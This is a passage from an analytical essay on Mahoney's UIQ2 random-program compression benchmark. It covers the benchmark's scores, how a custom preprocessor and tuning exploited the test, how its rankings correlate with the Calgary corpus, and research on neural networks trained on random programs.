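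Zenil's distinction also becomes less sharp when the data consist of a million short strings from random programs. Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s that the strings random programs print most often are, up to a constant, those with the shortest programs. Counting how often a string appears is therefore a way to estimate its algorithmic complexity. Fernando Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2014) did this in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, running a vast number of small machines and treating a string's frequency as a measure of its simplicity. A compressor that learns which of UIQ2's strings are common is doing something similar. It can score well without working out how any of the programs operate, so a high score is weaker evidence of reasoning.

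Yoran and colleagues also trained models on pairs of random programs and their outputs. These models compressed new sequences of the same kind better than earlier methods did, but the gains carried over poorly to real data. That counts against Mahoney's hope that random programs reward general ability, although the programs were written in a much narrower language than a universal machine's instruction set.

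Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) had more encouraging results in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They trained neural networks on the output of random programs for universal machines, and the networks learned prediction strategies that helped with some other artificial sequences. The two studies are compatible because artificial sequences are easier to predict than speech or DNA. A model trained on random programs may learn to recognize many simple patterns and still have to learn most of what it needs to know about any real source.

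## What the scores show about general ability

A compressor can get a low score because it is good at finding patterns in any data, or because its programmer studied UIQ2. The published results show signs of both.

### The ranking and its history

Most programs in the ranking use one of four methods:

- **LZ77** replaces a repeated string with a pointer to an earlier copy. Zip and 7zip do this.
- **BWT**, the Burrows–Wheeler transform, sorts the data by context and then applies a simple model, as *ZPAQ Utilities*, a page on Mahoney's website, describes it. Bzip2 is the best-known example.
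- **PPM**, prediction by partial matching, looks up which bytes have followed the last few bytes before. If that context is new, it tries a shorter one. Ppmonstr belongs to this family.
- **Context mixing** runs many models at once and combines their predictions of the next bit. Mahoney explains in *The PAQ Data Compression Programs* that PAQ6 used a weighted average, giving more weight to the models that had been most accurate, and that a neural network has done the combining since PAQ7.

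The table gives some scores from the *Generic Compression Benchmark*. Ppmonstr averages 24 bits per string, so multiplying a score by 24 gives the average compressed size of a string in bits.

| Program | Method | Date of test | Score | Bits per string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | | December 2008 | 2.1701 | 52.1 |
| zip | LZ77 | December 2008 | 1.3124 | 31.5 |
| bzip2 | BWT | December 2008 | 1.2260 | 29.5 |
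| ppmonstr | PPM | December 2008 | 1.0000 | 24.0 |
| paq8k2 | Context mixing | March 2009 | 0.9460 | 22.7 |
| zpaq with a preprocessor | Context mixing | September 2009 | 0.8750 | 21.0 |

A model that gives a string twice the probability encodes it in one fewer bit. The best entry needs three fewer bits per string than ppmonstr on average, so it gives a string about eight times the probability (as a geometric mean).

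General-purpose programs made most of the early progress. Within three days of the switch to UIQ2, paq8k reached 0.9618, and paq8k2 lowered the record to 0.9460 the following March. In September 2009 people began to adapt programs to the test. The compressor zpaq lets users design their own models in a configuration file. Its standard maximum setting had scored 1.0192 in March, and on September 11 a configuration named cuiq2_ver2 lowered that to 0.9529 but used about four times as much memory. Between September 14 and 22, a preprocessor written for UIQ2's strings lowered the record to 0.8750, which still stands.

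The exact order at the top means little. Two other people tested the winning combination of preprocessor, zpaq version and configuration, and both got 0.8761. Five other entries scored between 0.8753 and 0.8771, so a different test file could easily have put another program first.

### What the preprocessor found

Jan Ondrus, who also worked on several PAQ programs, wrote the preprocessor. It splits each string into a prefix that does not compress and an instruction to repeat some bits. This works because many of UIQ2's machines enter a loop and print the same few bits until they reach their step limit.

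Ordinary compressors often miss such repetition because they look for patterns in whole bytes. Suppose a machine prints 10110 eight times. Packed into bytes, the 40 bits are

10110101 10101101 01101011 01011010 11010110

All five bytes are different, and the sequence would start repeating only at the sixth, which is about where the average string ends. A compressor can still learn the sequence if other machines print it too, but it has to learn each such sequence separately, whereas with the preprocessor one rule covers them all.

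The preprocessor has no model of which strings are likely, yet by itself it reduces the file to a score of 1.3907, not far behind zip. It also helps every type of compressor:

| Compressor | Method | Score alone | Score with preprocessor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paq8k3 | Context mixing | 0.9490 | 0.8771 | 7.6% |
| ppmonstr | PPM | 1.0000 | 0.8983 | 10.2% |
| bbb | BWT | 1.0255 | 0.8775 | 14.4% |
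| 7zip | LZ77 | 1.1202 | 0.9762 | 12.9% |

(The settings or versions of bbb and 7zip differed slightly between the two tests.)

The preprocessor cuts paq8k3's lead over bbb from 0.0765 to 0.0004, which is within measurement error, and moves bbb ahead of ppmonstr. Much of paq8k3's original lead therefore probably came from detecting part of the repetition that the preprocessor makes explicit.

A test of general ability can reasonably reward detecting repetition, since any universal machine can loop and a Solomonoff predictor would predict looping output without being programmed specifically for it. But here Ondrus found the pattern, and the compressors only benefited from his discovery. The 34 best entries all use a version of the preprocessor. Without it or special options, the best score is paq8k3's 0.9455. The difference of about 0.07 shows roughly how much the score improved by exploiting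 a simple regularity that general compressors had failed to find by themselves.

The winning configuration also benefits from a model that Mahoney describes as stationary, meaning it gives old and new data equal weight. Many compressors favour recent data because the contents of real files change from one part to the next. UIQ2 draws every string from the same distribution, so a programmer who knows this can do better by weighting all the data equally. Mahoney concedes that he did not fully prevent such tuning.

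### Learning the distribution from the generator

The rules would let a programmer go further than Ondrus's preprocessor and build in a table of the strings that UIQ2 prints most often. Some arithmetic shows how well this would work.

A string with a probability of 2^−21 has an ideal code length of 21 bits, which is the average code length in the best entry. Such a string appears in about 38% of test files, usually once, so a compressor that uses only the test file has almost no chance to learn how common the string is. A programmer who generates 1,000 files in advance will see it about 480 times, enough to estimate its probability to within about 5%. At most 2^21, or 2.1 million, strings can be at least this common, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. A table of them would fit easily in an ordinary computer's memory. For rarer strings, the compressor could fall back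 on a general model.

A compressor like this would compress UIQ2's output very well but might be useless on other data. No published entry seems to be this specialized, so 0.8750 is probably not the lowest possible score.

Mahoney chose the limits on UIQ2's machines so that a search like AIXItl's would be hopeless for the most complex strings. But a compressor can predict these strings about as well without searching. If a 128-bit string has no program shorter than 128 bits, finding its program saves no space over storing the bits as they are. For a common string, counting how often it occurs gives the right probability. Searching would help only with strings that have a short program, are too rare to have turned up in advance, and follow a pattern the model doesn't know. UIQ2 can produce few such strings, because its machines stop after 256 steps and can't do much computing between output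 bits.

### Agreement with the Calgary corpus

According to Mahoney, compressors generally rank in a similar order on this benchmark and on others. Readers can check this in his textbook, which also lists results for the Calgary corpus, a set of 14 files from 1987 that are mostly English text or program code.

For 40 programs that appear in both tables with the same or nearly the same version and settings, the rank correlation is about 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Mahoney is right about most programs. The largest exception is arbc2z, a simple model by David Scott that predicts each byte from the two before it, which ranks 13th of the 40 on random programs and 36th on the Calgary corpus. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.94.

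| Program | Score on random programs | Calgary corpus (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| ppmonstr | 1.0000 | 669,497 |
| ctw | 1.0399 | 997,381 |
| arbc2z | 1.0660 | 1,155,175 |
| 7zip | 1.1202 | 824,573 |
| fpaq2 | 1.1342 | 935,598 |
| bzip2 | 1.2260 | 860,097 |
| zip | 1.3124 | 1,023,037 |

Arbc2z beats 7zip, bzip2 and zip on random programs but loses to all three on the Calgary files. Ctw and fpaq2 also do much better against bzip2 on random programs than on the Calgary files.

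The length of the strings explains much of this. They average about 5.5 bytes before the closing zero, and each comes from a different machine. At the third byte of a string, only the two bytes before it help, because a longer context would reach back into an unrelated string. Fpaq0, which uses no context, scores 1.8927. Fcm1 uses one byte of context and scores 1.3459, and arbc2z uses two and scores 1.0660. Ppmonstr uses up to twelve bytes, yet its output is only 6% smaller than arbc2z's. On the Calgary corpus, where words and phrases recur over long distances, its output is 42% smaller. The programs differ in other ways too, but the gap between 6% and 42% is large.

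Ppmd, a faster relative of ppmonstr, points the same way. On random programs its score improves from about 1.08 to 1.03 when the user shortens its longest context from four bytes to three. On the Calgary corpus, lengthening it to sixteen bytes makes the output 6% smaller. (The memory settings changed as well, which may account for part of both differences.)

Short strings also put LZ77 at a disadvantage, because replacing a match with a pointer saves space only if the match is fairly long. Their length does not explain why bzip2 does so badly, since other BWT programs, including bbb, score below 1.05.

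The high correlation suggests that the benchmark measures some real, general ability to model data, because programs that do well on text and code mostly do well here too. But it also means that the results add little to those of older benchmarks, and the clearest disagreement arises because the strings are short, which has nothing to do with generality. Programs designed for unknown data did not clearly do better than others, although Mahoney had predicted that they would. Paq8hp12any comes from a series that Alexander Rhatushnyak developed for the text of the Hutter Prize, although its name suggests that he adapted it to other data. It scored 0.9823, better than ppmonstr and almost as good as the general-purpose paq8f at 0.9783.

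### Neural networks trained on random programs

The newest test in the ranking dates from May 17, 2011, although Mahoney was still updating his text benchmark in March 2026. The ranking includes no large language models. Someone could now train a large neural network on unlimited output from UIQ2 and enter it without any penalty for its size, and it would probably do very well. Researchers have since used other random programs to study whether this kind of training makes a network better at anything else.

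Grau-Moya and colleagues wrote their random programs in a variant of BF. They ran each program for up to 1,000 steps and had several types of network predict the output, up to 256 symbols at a time. Larger networks predicted better. The researchers also removed redundant instructions from the programs that had printed the sequences and calculated how many bits it would take to specify the shortened programs. All the networks needed fewer bits than this to encode the sequences, although they never saw the programs. One reason is that many programs can print the same sequence, and a good predictor adds up their probabilities. The researchers call the comparison loose, but it supports the point that prediction does not require finding the program.

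Training transformers on random programs only slightly improved their accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that their machine does not necessarily give high probability to tasks people care about.

Transfer to real data was clearer in Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025). Bloem passed random characters through neural networks with random weights, often several times over, and trained transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences. The transformers then had to predict English Wikipedia, a German book, and program code, none of which they had seen in training. They did substantially better than a Markov model that was fitted to the same preceding text and counted what had followed the last few characters. Larger transformers did better still. But on most of the artificial test sets the transformers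 did worse than the Markov model, and they could not solve even the simple task of predicting that six random bits will be followed by the same bits in reverse.

Bloem also tried training on the random programs of Grau-Moya and colleagues, but the random networks worked better. He suggests this is because the networks do more computation in the same time, or because their output happens to be more like natural language.

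Philosophers and theorists disagree about whether any such training could be universal. *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues that every learning algorithm needs restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others. Bloem accepts that no pattern holds across all possible data, but argues that we need only assume a computer could have produced the data, which should be true of nearly everything we might want to analyse. This argument defends Solomonoff's ideal better than it defends UIQ2, which samples only what very small machines can print in 256 steps.

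*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about a fixed generator. It compares two ways of choosing programs for a network to learn from. In one, the programs came from a fixed random distribution that favoured short ones, as UIQ2's does in effect. In the other, a second network wrote the programs and earned a reward when their output would move the learner further in the direction it had already been improving. Random noise and patterns the learner has already mastered earn little under this rule, because they leave it nothing to learn.

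With programs chosen by the second network, the learner got steadily better at predicting text, images, music and speech without training on any of them, although the researchers used some web text and DNA to choose the training settings. With the fixed distribution, the learner improved much more slowly and showed little ability to work out a new task from examples, such as finding the larger of two numbers. The learner given chosen programs could do this. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the difference between them might shrink or grow at larger sizes.

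Most random programs apparently do nothing interesting. Cowsik and colleagues searched 164 million programs from the fixed distribution for five kinds of mathematical sequence and found only the simplest, in which each number exceeds the last by the same amount. They found no Fibonacci numbers or powers. The network that wrote its own programs found all five kinds within 512 rounds of training. UIQ2 uses a different machine, but its programs are just as random and stop sooner. A network could therefore learn to predict UIQ2's strings almost perfectly while learning little beyond how short loops behave.
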